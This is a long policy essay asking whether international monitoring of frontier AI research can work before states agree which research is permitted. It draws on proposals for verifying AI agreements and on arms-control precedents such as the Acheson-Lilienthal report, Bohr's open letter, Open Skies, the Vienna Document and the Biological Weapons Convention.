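# Does International Monitoring of Advanced AI Research Need an Agreement on What Is Permitted?

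## What monitoring is for, and what the dispute is about

International monitoring of AI research would let states, or inspectors working for them, see what one another's laboratories are doing. So far it is mostly a set of proposals. The case for it starts from harms that cross borders. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, name easier access to weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI systems, and they argue from the history of arms control that such shared dangers can lead even rival powers to cooperate. Supporters of monitoring disagree about what should come first. Some want states to open their research to each other and settle later what to forbid. Others hold that inspectors cannot know what to look for until states agree which projects may go ahead. The first view appeared in the press in July 2026, when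 Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wanted to delay superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) until 2040, in part by forcing AI laboratories to be more transparent.

Suppose inspectors from several countries visit a laboratory under an agreement that lets them read its code and experiment records. They find a team testing a new training method that seems to bring a model to the same level of skill with half the computation. The agreement has no rule on whether such work may go ahead. What should the inspectors report?

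Without an agreed rule on what is permitted, inspectors can describe what they saw but cannot report a breach. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways of checking that laboratories keep to limits on AI research, including software that screens a laboratory's code and passes on only what bears on compliance. Scher's sample finding is "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". An inspector can observe from the code that it implements a novel training algorithm, but needs a rule to conclude that this is restricted research. Scher deliberately leaves the rule open because his subject is how to check limits, not where to set them.

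The inspectors in the example have a *scope rule*, which sets what the laboratory must disclose, but no *research boundary*, which would sort projects into permitted and forbidden. *Transparency* means that states or the public can see what research is going on, whether or not any rule forbids some of it. *Steering* means that states agree which research may go ahead and act on that agreement. A state can want both. The dispute is over whether transparency is useful before steering begins.

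Transparency still needs some agreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026) lists what a project's overseers would have to settle: who sees the algorithms, who can look into the data centres in real time, who hears about experiments in progress, and after how long a delay. States would have to bargain over each of these. But they would have less at stake in agreeing on a scope rule than on a research boundary. A scope rule drawn too widely would make a harmless project file reports and perhaps reveal a trade secret, while a research boundary drawn too widely would stop the project altogether.

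In the draft treaty that Scher builds on, "restricted research" covers both controlled research, which goes ahead under monitoring, and banned research. Scher uses the term only for banned research.

"Monitoring" here means the regular collection of information about research, for whatever purpose. Arms control uses the word more narrowly. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement, monitoring as the means of obtaining that information, and transparency simply as openness. The United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), written by a panel of government experts, defines verification in nearly the same way. These definitions would settle the dispute too easily in favour of people who want agreement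 on what is permitted first, because without obligations there is no compliance to judge, and so no verification for monitoring to serve. Yet intelligence services watch foreign weapons programmes that no treaty forbids, and nobody finds this incoherent.

### Three purposes

Most people think of monitoring as a way to catch violations. UNIDIR adds that a good system also deters cheating and lets honest states show that they are honest. All three purposes depend on a research boundary, since a state cannot break a rule that does not exist, or prove that it keeps one. According to the United Nations panel, whether anyone can detect non-compliance also depends partly on how precisely the rule is worded. A ban on "dangerous AI research" would help inspectors little more than no ban at all, while a ban on training methods that cut the computation needed for general-purpose models by more than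 a stated fraction would give them something to measure.

Monitoring for warning, by contrast, is meant to prevent surprise and sets no limit on what anyone may develop. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments need to see into AI development to know when to restrain it, and need to know this before a laboratory builds a catastrophically dangerous system or one that can automate AI research. He suggests states could start now by telling each other where their major data centres are and what their internal models can do. An inspector with this job would report that the new method works, that it halves the computation, and that the laboratory has booked a large cluster for the spring, and would leave each government to draw its own conclusion.

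But it is unclear how alarming a halving is. Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return lie and that benchmark scores are hard to translate into a level of risk. Warning therefore also requires some idea of what is dangerous, but governments don't have to agree on it. Washington and Beijing can judge the same report by different standards, and either can change its standard without asking the other.

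Monitoring can also be used to find out what is dangerous, and the AI 2040 plan relies heavily on this purpose. Officials will have to decide which capabilities are too risky and which algorithms to allow, but the only technical experts with up-to-date information they could currently consult work for the companies being regulated. The plan proposes total research transparency, which would make nearly all frontier AI research public but keep model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, secret. Inspectors would share the method itself, so that outsiders could test whether it makes models harder to control. If the purpose is to learn what is dangerous, it makes little sense to require agreement on what is permitted before monitoring starts, because the people drawing the boundary would be guessing. But this learning has no natural end, and laboratories keep building in the meantime.

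### Four possible regimes

Disclosure and limits can each be present or absent, which gives four regimes. The table shows how the new training method would fare in each.

| | No agreed limits on research | Agreed limits on research |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed disclosure | States rely on their own intelligence services. A state that hears of the method has no rule to appeal to. | States promise restraint and check on each other from outside. A state that hears of the method can accuse, but will struggle to prove anything. |
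| Agreed disclosure | Inspectors see the method and describe it. Each state decides for itself what to make of it. | Inspectors see the method, compare it with the boundary and report a verdict, if the boundary is clear enough to give one. |

Arms treaties provide examples for every cell in which states agreed on something. Real arrangements come in degrees. States might cap the size of training runs but leave research unrestricted, or open their civilian laboratories to inspection but not their military ones.

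Those who would open the research first want to start at the bottom left of the table and move right one decision at a time. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the AI Futures Project's scheme, quotes its central rule that states let each other see all the AI research, and if one dislikes what another is doing, they talk and "perhaps agree to ban it". Those who want a boundary first would go straight to the bottom right. Barnett holds that steering or slowing AI development takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. If he is right, inspectors who begin without a boundary could keep using most of their equipment after states draw one.

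### What AI research looks like from outside

AI progress comes mainly from compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a system, measured in operations (FLOP) or number of chips. Algorithms are the methods engineers use to build and train a model. Data is the material the model learns from.

Scher argues for restricting research because compute, algorithms and data can substitute for one another. If states cap only compute, better algorithms and data will keep raising capabilities under the cap. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. That range is too wide to rely on heavily, but even at the low end, a cap meant to prevent a given level of capability would have to fall 27-fold in three years.

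Compute is the only one of these inputs that takes up much space. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, and a few factories make nearly all of the high-end ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore favours tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres.

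Ideas leave no such trail. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developing about half of them had required the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips. He considers that few chips effectively undetectable. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team must eventually test its idea with a lot of compute, which makes the team easier to notice. Covert projects, meaning research hidden from an agreement's inspectors, are thus a difficulty for both camps, because defining what is permitted does not help inspectors find a site they don't know about.

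Inspectors can also see an experiment without being able to tell what it is for. The AI 2040 plan gives the example of new model designs that are both more sample-efficient and more interpretable. Such models would be more capable because they learn more from the same data, and safer because people can follow how they reach their answers. The same team and code would advance both capability and safety. The plan also discusses "neuralese", research into new kinds of model that would damage people's ability to read a model's reasoning and check it for trouble. An inspector might recognise a neuralese experiment at once, but somebody would still have to decide whether the loss of readable reasoning is bad enough to forbid it.

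Even where states have made that decision, monitoring may not lead to a verdict. The United Nations panel warned that with dual-use items, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, attempts to break the rules may not be "detectable or confirmable as illicit". The new training method could easily be such a case if the rules depended on how the laboratory intended to use it.

### One question or three

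Whether monitoring needs an agreement on what is permitted is really three questions, and evidence on one of them may leave the others untouched.

One question is whether monitoring is logically possible without a research boundary. It is possible for warning and for learning, since neither involves a verdict. Catching violations does require a boundary, because inspectors need a rule to apply. That rule need not come from an agreement between states, though agreement is the most familiar source. *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2025) summarises a proposal by Tamara Patton and Pavel Podvig called "demonstrative verification", in which a state decides on its own to prove to an international audience that it is meeting its obligations, using a detailed protocol, open data and perhaps independent observers. The proposal does not need a treaty, though it still relies on obligations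 that the state has taken on. The United Nations panel likewise counts Security Council decisions as a source of obligations.

Whether monitoring without a boundary works in practice is a separate question. Inspectors who have only a scope rule might collect more material than they can review. They might identify the rare experiment that matters, or they might forward everything to their governments, which could then miss it. A boundary would narrow the search, but it could also draw attention away from anything its drafters failed to foresee. The evidence has to come from inspectorates and auditors that have tried monitoring without one, and from studies of what instruments can detect.

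What states would accept also matters. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) stresses that law and politics shape verification as much as technique does. Transparency seems the lighter demand, since nobody has to stop anything. Steering requires restraint, and Baker and colleagues think that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can trust others to do the same. That trust usually requires disclosure as well.

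But an agreed boundary can reduce how much has to be disclosed, because inspectors who know what they are looking for can ignore the rest. UNIDIR describes how, under some treaties, hosts may shroud equipment, switch off computers and confine visitors to designated areas. Scher's screening software, which would report findings without revealing the code, relies on the same idea. Inspectors sent to learn what is dangerous cannot work with these restrictions, because they do not yet know which machine to look at. The AI 2040 plan says that leading AI companies and large parts of the American executive branch would dislike total research transparency, partly because governments are reluctant to give rivals information that could be used against them.

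Wording that helps governments accept an agreement can also make it harder to apply. UNIDIR observes that negotiators sometimes postpone definitions to make a treaty easier to conclude, and that this may put its implementation at risk. The limit on research that governments are most willing to agree to may then be too vague for inspectors to apply to the new training method.

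## The arguments for and against monitoring without agreed limits

Governments faced this choice over atomic energy, and both positions on AI research have precedents in that debate. Between 1946 and 1950, scientists and officials argued about whether inspectors could protect nations from each other's atomic programmes, and about what those nations would have to agree on first.

### Atomic energy, 1946 to 1950

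In early 1946, the usual proposal for controlling the atomic bomb was that nations would promise not to make one, carry on with their own atomic industries and let international inspectors check. Five consultants studied the problem for the State Department and concluded unanimously that this proposal offered no prospect of security. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

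Work on atomic power and work on atomic bombs share most of their steps. Under the proposal, a nation could lawfully mine uranium and run a reactor that makes plutonium, and would break its promise only when it put the plutonium in a weapon. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what the operators meant to do. They would need to understand every plant as well as its operators did, but they would soon fall behind, because an agency that only inspects does no research. Barnard and colleagues pointed out that inspectors can't search intelligently for a factory that runs on a principle they have never heard of.

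The consultants also doubted that able people would work as inspectors. They cited an estimate that one diffusion plant, which separates the explosive form of uranium from the rest, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would question staff of every rank, see industrial secrets and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Each nation would also have a reason to start a secret programme because it suspected the others.

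The consultants were criticizing a particular limit, since the proposal already banned the bomb. They objected that the ban depended on purpose and left every activity leading up to the bomb open to every nation. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the uranium and thorium mines, run the plants that produced bomb material and do all the research on atomic explosives. Nobody else could lawfully do any of this. If a national government opened a uranium mine, that alone would be a "red light", whatever the government said the ore was for. Barnard and colleagues reasoned that finding an operation that should not exist is far easier than telling whether the operator of a lawful one is misusing it. This is a strong argument for settling limits first, but only if inspectors can see when those limits are broken.

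The consultants classed an activity as dangerous if it would solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning it into a weapon. Mining, enrichment, plutonium reactors and explosives research were dangerous by this test. Radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors were safe. The test depended on what equipment could physically do, so inspectors would not have to guess at anyone's intentions. Almost all research was safe, and nations and universities could study what they liked under light supervision, except in explosives.

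Power reactors posed a problem because nations wanted them and they ran on bomb material. The consultants proposed denaturing the fuel, which meant mixing it with another isotope of the same element so that it could still produce power but was unsuitable for explosives. Isotopes of the same element behave alike chemically, so a nation would need a large separation plant to recover the explosive material. The consultants therefore considered power reactors with denatured fuel safe, as long as someone supervised them. They thought a nation would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one such reactor into a few bombs.

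Denaturing soon looked less reliable. After the State Department published the report on 28 March 1946, the public began to ask how much safety denaturing offered. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, gathered twelve of its scientists to answer. In a statement published on 9 April in the State Department press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they wrote that denaturing would in some cases make a bomb much less effective without ruling it out. A nation starting from nothing would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material, but a nation that already had plants would need only months. Unless others could be reasonably sure that no such plants existed, they should not count on even a year. Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, who had both helped write the original report, signed the statement. The scientists still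 expected denaturing to help, and noted that nobody had called it a complete safeguard. But the line between safe and dangerous activities was supposed to make hidden plants less of a worry, and its safe side now depended partly on knowing that nobody had one.

Barnard and colleagues themselves used denaturing as an example of why the line "will not stay fixed". They gave explosives research to the Authority partly so that it would be the first to know when the line had to move. Their scheme started with a boundary but relied on continual learning to adjust it.

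The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report based its plan for controlling atomic energy partly on the fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. It acknowledged that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from common materials such as clay or iron. Advanced chips play roughly the role in AI that uranium plays in atomic energy, but only for large training runs. Experiments that need just a handful of chips are harder to control because a few chips are much easier to obtain.

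The Soviet Union rejected a version of the scheme, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations, and by 1950 the talks there had produced nothing. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had taken part in the wartime project, argued in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) that governments could not agree on control because they did not trust each other, and would not trust each other without free access to information. He concluded that a "decisive initial step towards openness" had to come before any agreement. He meant openness about almost everything, including industry and military preparations.

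Both camps can quote Bohr, because he had not always put openness first. His letter quotes memoranda he had written for statesmen since 1944. In the earliest, for President Roosevelt, he wrote that nations would hardly make such concessions unless they were guaranteed common security at the same time. In 1945 he wanted every major technical enterprise to be open to international control, with a standing committee of experts to recommend changes in the controls. On visits to the United States in 1946 and 1948, he began to suggest to American statesmen that openness should come first.

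Bohr's later argument depends on openness producing trust and trust producing agreement. But a government that inspects its rival's laboratories and finds a programme two years ahead of its own may well become more frightened. For a related reason, Acheson's committee wanted disclosure to follow agreement in stages, as it explained in its letter introducing the 1946 report. It estimated that even the information needed to debate the plan might save a capable nation as much as a year of a five-year bomb programme.

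Bohr argued that a government that refused an offer of openness would in effect admit that it lacked confidence in its own cause, and that the offer would strengthen everyone who wanted cooperation. This pressure works best on governments that care what the public thinks. Bohr conceded that openness would demand more of countries that had built new social orders in seclusion.

Something like Bohr's first step came almost forty years later, when Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, opened Soviet nuclear weapons and missile defence programmes to international scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. Frank von Hippel describes this in an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), a meeting about the letter, and believes that it helped to end the nuclear arms race. He may be right, but Gorbachev already wanted agreements, which could explain both the openness and what followed.

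### The case for limits first, as an argument

Applied to AI research, the steering position can rest on a short argument:

1. The job of a monitor is to report violations.
2. A violation exists only relative to a rule about what researchers may do.
3. Without an agreement, states have no common rule about what researchers may do.
4. Therefore, without an agreement, a monitor has nothing to report.

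Premise 2 is true by definition. Premise 3 has exceptions, since obligations can come from elsewhere, but it fairly describes most AI research. Premise 1 is the weak point, because a monitor's purpose may instead be to warn or to learn, and both purposes need only a scope rule.

A scope rule also creates violations of its own. If every laboratory must declare its training runs above a certain size, an undeclared run is a breach, and an inspector can report it without judging whether it was dangerous. The consultants in 1946 wanted the mere existence of a mine to be illegal for the same reason, so that nobody had to ask what the ore was for. But if a laboratory declares a run and carries it out openly, the inspector has no breach to report, however alarming the run may be.

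Those who want limits first can drop premise 1 and still have a decent argument. Inspectors can't look at everything, so someone has to decide what is worth disclosing, and the obvious criterion is danger. If states can agree on which research is dangerous enough to disclose, they have surely settled most of the questions involved in agreeing on which research is dangerous enough to ban.

### Whether a scope rule brings the boundary back

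How far this argument succeeds depends on the wording of the scope rule. One option is to require disclosure of everything. In 1948 Bohr wanted access to information "of any kind desired", and the AI Futures Project's total research transparency comes close to this for frontier AI. Nobody then has to judge how dangerous a project is before disclosing it, but someone still has to make that judgement when deciding which disclosures to read and what to exempt. The AI Futures Project would keep model weights secret, presumably because somebody has judged them too risky or too valuable to share.

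Another option is to set a threshold for a physical quantity, such as the computation used in a training run. Whoever chooses the threshold will probably have danger in mind, but states can agree on a number without agreeing on the reason for it. One government may fear biological weapons, another the loss of control over AI systems, and a third being overtaken, yet all three could accept the same threshold. Setting it too low would create some unnecessary paperwork for laboratories.

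States most clearly still need to agree on a boundary when the rule for what must be monitored refers to danger. Robert Oppenheimer, in a 1964 essay that the Substack writer johnw quotes, recalled Bohr's view that everything which might threaten the world's security would have to be open to the world. To apply that rule to AI research, inspectors would have to decide whether a new training method might pose such a threat, and inspectors from different countries could easily disagree. Also, if states disclose only dangerous work, a state that lists a project partly admits that it is dangerous, and rivals may demand that the state stop it.

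A scope rule usually needs some shared judgement about danger, but the judgement can be much cruder than a ban would require. Many projects that might be dangerous are ones nobody would forbid. States that agree on which projects might be dangerous would still have to settle most of the terms of a ban, because the hard cases are the projects that are also valuable.

### Errors and disagreements: an invented example

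Suppose inspectors monitor 10,000 research projects, and states have agreed on a boundary that forbids 10 of them. The inspectors' detector flags 95% of the forbidden projects and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These numbers are invented.

On average the detector flags 9.5 of the 10 forbidden projects. It also flags 5% of the other 9,990, which is 499.5. The share of its flags that are right is

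9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 499.5) ≈ 0.019,

or about 2%. For each real breach the inspectors would chase more than fifty innocent teams, even though everyone agrees on the rules. Forbidden projects are so rare that even a small error rate among the permitted ones produces most of the flags. For half the flags to be right, the rate of false alarms would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

Inspectors could check each flagged project again. If the second check were as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 27% of the remaining flags would be right. A third such check would raise this to about 87%. But real checks are unlikely to be independent, because code that confuses one reviewer will often confuse the next.

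Now suppose that the detector is perfect but the two states disagree about what is forbidden. Both want to forbid the same 10 projects, and one thinks that the boundary also covers 500 more. The detector flags all 510, of which 10 are breaches that both states recognise and 500 are disputed. The share of undisputed breaches is again about 2%, but this time better instruments would not improve it, because the states disagree about what "dangerous research" means. They would have to negotiate, though they need not settle everything at once. Settling 450 of the 500 cases, in either direction, would leave 50 disputes.

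With only a scope rule, inspectors could describe the 510 projects without calling any of them a breach, so these 500 disputes would not arise in the inspectorate. But a government alarmed by its rival's projects might still start similar ones, or threaten the rival to make it stop. This may not be better than 500 formal disputes, which at least give the two governments something definite to argue about.

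The 1946 consultants were in effect trying to reduce false alarms. If only the Authority may mine uranium, few innocent activities look like a breach. A limit on AI research would help inspectors in this way only if permitted projects looked different from forbidden ones.

### When disclosure exposes a state to attack

Monitoring can cause worse problems than unnecessary forms and wasted inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections can endanger the inspected state. They use this to explain why states seldom limit their arms, even when a deal could leave both sides better off. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but they find it incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by allowing inspections.

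In their model, state A does the monitoring and state B may arm. In each period A either takes costly action against B, such as war or an arms build-up, or offers to divide whatever the two are disputing. B decides whether to open up to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can still invest in new weapons, at a cost k and with a probability λ of success in that period. If B invests, A receives a signal of it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. In a deal, B promises not to arm and A rewards it with better terms. B keeps the promise only if

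δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The left side is what B stands to lose by cheating. S is the value the deal creates for the two states together, compared with its collapse, and so is the most A can offer as a reward. The term in square brackets is the chance that A finds out, either because B's investment succeeds and everybody sees the result, or because it fails and A detects it anyway. The right side is the temptation to cheat. W is what B can expect once it has the new weapons, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and δ discounts the future. A deal therefore needs a minimum level of τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

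They also derive a maximum level of monitoring, the security requirement. Inspectors who can see whether B is arming may also learn where its forces are and how weak they are, so more monitoring improves A's chances in a conflict. Past a certain point, A would do better to attack than to keep to the deal, so B will not accept that much monitoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A needs at least a 60% chance of detecting cheating, but B is safe only if that chance is no higher than 40%. No deal is then possible, although both states would gain from one. If monitoring gave A no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, however strong B's temptation to cheat.

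Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but inspectors could confirm this only with access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that had concealed the programmes. Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In their account, Saddam obstructed the inspectors to protect himself, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons.

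People who want limits first can point out that in this model B always stays closed unless there is a deal not to arm. But B gains nothing from openness except the deal, so Coe and Vaynman have partly assumed this result. The model leaves out other reasons a state might open its laboratories, such as to see its rival's in return or to get outside help in finding out what is dangerous.

The model's assumption that A never receives a false alarm matters more for AI research. In the model, the signal is always clean if B has not armed, whereas 98% of the invented detector's flags above were false alarms. Ruling out false alarms means assuming that both sides know exactly what counts as arming, which amounts to a very clear research boundary.

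The model does not support every limit, however. A limit that inspectors can check only by walking through a defence laboratory leaves the host as exposed as before. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which a few large plants make, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which a state could do at any of its many military bases. The production ban is easier to monitor safely because the plants are conspicuous and hold fewer unrelated secrets.

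### Warning as a bargain

Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, applies this trade-off to AI and considers an agreement designed to give warning. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation. Runs could be any size, but an undeclared run above the threshold would be a breach. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access if the two did not match.

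Daley calls warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap", but a useful one, because it makes surprise less harmful without stopping anyone's work. The bargain is attractive when both states expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from a sudden scramble to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. If a large lead might be decisive and permanent, the state that is behind may welcome warning, but the leader has no reason to give it. Daley assumes that the conditions hold and does not claim to have shown it.

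This makes it less clear that transparency is less demanding for states than limits are. A cap at today's level would at least preserve the leader's advantage, while warning of the leader's progress would show its rival how fast it needs to advance, and perhaps which research to pursue. The leader could reasonably prefer the cap, although the state in second place might refuse an agreement that kept it behind. If negotiators begin with disclosure because they think it is easier, the leader will probably still find it hard to accept.

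How much a state reveals under monitoring also depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how mixed civilian and military uses complicate arms control. Daley borrows its comparison of missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with fermenters, which may be making beer, vaccines or biological agents in a factory full of unrelated commercial secrets. A large computing cluster falls between the two, because outsiders can find it but its owner may use it for research, commercial products and intelligence analysis at once.

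Even modest records could reveal a good deal. Repeated reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and reports of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images and hiring data. It could also keep the records and analyse them again in a few years with better AI systems. Daley therefore wants monitoring to be "filterable", so that inspectors can learn whether a state is complying without learning its secrets, and the state can check what they collected, kept and passed on. Daley says it is still conjecture whether any system could do this against a determined state.

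Filtering needs a narrow question, such as whether the laboratory declared a run and whether that run was above the threshold. Answering this requires only a scope rule. Whether research is dangerous is a broader question. Warning based on a quantity of computation might therefore reveal less than trying to learn which research is dangerous, although neither requires a ban. But as algorithms improve, the states would have to keep lowering the threshold or accept later warning. They would also have to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. In the test-ban talks of 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, and Daley treats both figures as political judgements.

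### Surveillance in the vulnerable world

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines monitoring on a far larger scale. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One example is an easy way for individuals to destroy a city with common materials. Some people would use it whatever the penalty, so states would have to catch them while they were still preparing. Bostrom pictures everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would report suspicious behaviour to an officer, who could send the police. If the cost fell to about $140 per person each year, he calculates, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world output.

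The cameras in this surveillance system don't need a list of forbidden acts, since they record everybody all the time, but the software needs at least a rough idea of what is suspicious. The police need more than that, because Bostrom defines preventive policing as the capacity to stop any action that is "highly illegal", which implies that somebody has already made it illegal. He also asks whether officers could tell preparations for such an action apart from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. In his main example, the list of forbidden acts is short and uncontroversial, because destroying a city is already a serious crime.

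A state could therefore start recording today, write its law next month and search the old recordings for breaches. But its officers would have no agreed ground for stopping anyone until the law was written. People who want to open AI research to monitoring before agreeing on limits can accept that delay, provided that nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

Bostrom treats getting states to agree as a separate problem from surveillance, and one that only effective global governance could solve. A government that could enforce any rule perfectly at home would still need other governments to adopt the same rule, and they might refuse.

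A list of forbidden research would be harder to write than a list of crimes, because some entries would have to describe discoveries that nobody has made. Bostrom allows that there may be clues to whether a discovery is dangerous before anyone makes it, and he suggests some entries himself. He says researchers should not work on bioweapons or on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, and should think twice before they speed up DNA synthesis machines. An inspector could not enforce the last of these, though it is sensible advice for scientists.

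Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom left out an essential step. He says that before anyone increases oversight or curbs a line of research, experts should map the space of possible technologies and mark the dangers on each branch, using methods such as patent analysis and surveys of specialists. He answers the objection that this is too complex by saying that people have often called a thing impossible shortly before someone did it, and that the burden of proof lies with the sceptic. This reply is not very reassuring, because inspectors would need a map that is right about particular dangers. An up-to-date map of AI research would also have to cover unpublished work inside companies, which the mapmakers could not see until somebody made the companies disclose it.

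## What arms treaties show

Governments have used monitoring and limits on weapons both separately and together. Their experience is a partial test of whether monitoring works without agreed limits. The relevant facts about each treaty are what the parties forbade, what they could see, and what happened when they suspected one another.

### Open Skies: looking without limits

The Treaty on Open Skies comes close to pure transparency. Its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and photograph armed forces that the treaty does not limit. Dwight Eisenhower proposed such flights in 1955, but the Soviet Union refused, claiming he wanted them for spying. George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, states signed the treaty in 1992, and flights began in 2002.

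The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* sets out the treaty's detailed scope rule. No member can put any of its territory off limits. Visitors must give 72 hours' notice of their arrival and submit a flight plan at least a day before take-off. The host may ask for changes to the plan only for safety or logistics. The cameras must be sharp enough to identify artillery and fighter aircraft, but no sharper than an agreed resolution. The host receives a copy of all the images, and any other member can buy one. Each member must accept a yearly quota of flights that depends loosely on its size. The United States had to accept up to 42, Russia and Belarus together also 42, and Portugal two.

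Members of the Open Skies Treaty made more than 1,500 observation flights between 2002 and 2019. The treaty did not limit the weapons they could own, which shows that monitoring can run for years without an agreement on what is permitted. It helped that members already agreed on what counted as a tank, and that many of them had capped their tanks and aircraft in the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

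The treaty also led to accusations of cheating, but these concerned the observation flights rather than the military forces being observed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), the United States complained that Russia restricted flights over Moscow, over Kaliningrad and along the border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) quotes Secretary of State Mike Pompeo giving Russian non-compliance as a reason for the American withdrawal that November. A government can therefore use alleged breaches of a scope rule as grounds for leaving a treaty.

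Russia left a year later because the remaining members might share pictures of its territory with the United States. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Moscow had asked them to promise in writing that they would not, and to guarantee that they would allow flights over American bases in Europe. Sixteen European governments rejected Russia's deadline but offered to keep talking. The withdrawal took effect on 18 December 2021. The other 32 members kept the treaty going, but almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members don't fly over each other.

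An agreement to open AI research to monitoring would face the same problem if some members were allied with a state outside it. Each laboratory would have to consider who might see its work second-hand.

### The Vienna Document: a question without an answer

The Vienna Document applies to the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). According to the OSCE's summary, these states share information on their forces, equipment and defence planning, and accept inspections and evaluation visits. The document sets hardly any limits on what those forces may do. If a state sees unusual military activity in a neighbouring state, it can ask for an explanation.

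On Friday 11 February 2022, as Russian troops massed near its border, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia for an explanation. Russia had until Sunday to reply (Defense News, *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements*, 2022). The Russian delegation dismissed the request and stayed away from the consultations, saying that Russia was doing nothing unusual (TASS, *Ukraine's request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless*). The other states met anyway on 18 February, six days before Russia invaded. At the meeting, the American ambassador estimated that Russia had 169,000 to 190,000 people in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January, according to *U.S. Statement for the Vienna Document Joint PC-FSC Chapter III Meeting* (2022), which the American mission to the OSCE published.

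The warning was accurate, but it does not seem to have come from the Vienna Document. *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (Hernández 2023) reports that Russia stopped hosting visits early in 2022, citing Covid-19. In 2021 Russia had also declined to explain a build-up, though it let Swiss inspectors visit two border regions. In a statement published by the OSCE (2022), Lithuania complained that the procedure works only if the questioned state engages with it. Russia's neighbours still learned something from its refusal.

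A cap on troops near the border would have left less room for argument than the word "unusual", and Ukraine could have pointed to a specific breach. But Russia probably would not have kept to a cap, since it was willing to break the United Nations Charter by invading.

Later in 2022, the Russian defence minister, Sergey Shoigu, said that without trust a verification mechanism "becomes a source of intelligence information". Russia then refused to hand over its annual military data for 2023, saying the report would reach Ukraine and the Czech Republic, which had suspended exchanges with Russia. Russia was at war by then, so the refusal fits Coe and Vaynman's point that openness is most dangerous to a state when its rivals can use what they learn to attack it.

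### The Biological Weapons Convention: limits without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has the opposite design, in which members agree on what is forbidden but nobody inspects them. Article I bans developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify. This *general-purpose criterion* forbids by purpose rather than by a list of substances, so negotiators didn't have to predict which organisms scientists would one day make. However, someone who finds a freezer full of anthrax has to know what it is for to tell whether it is banned. The ban also begins at development, and Article I does not mention research.

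A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Since 1987, members have also been asked to file voluntary yearly declarations about their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual disease outbreaks, but in most years fewer than half have done so.

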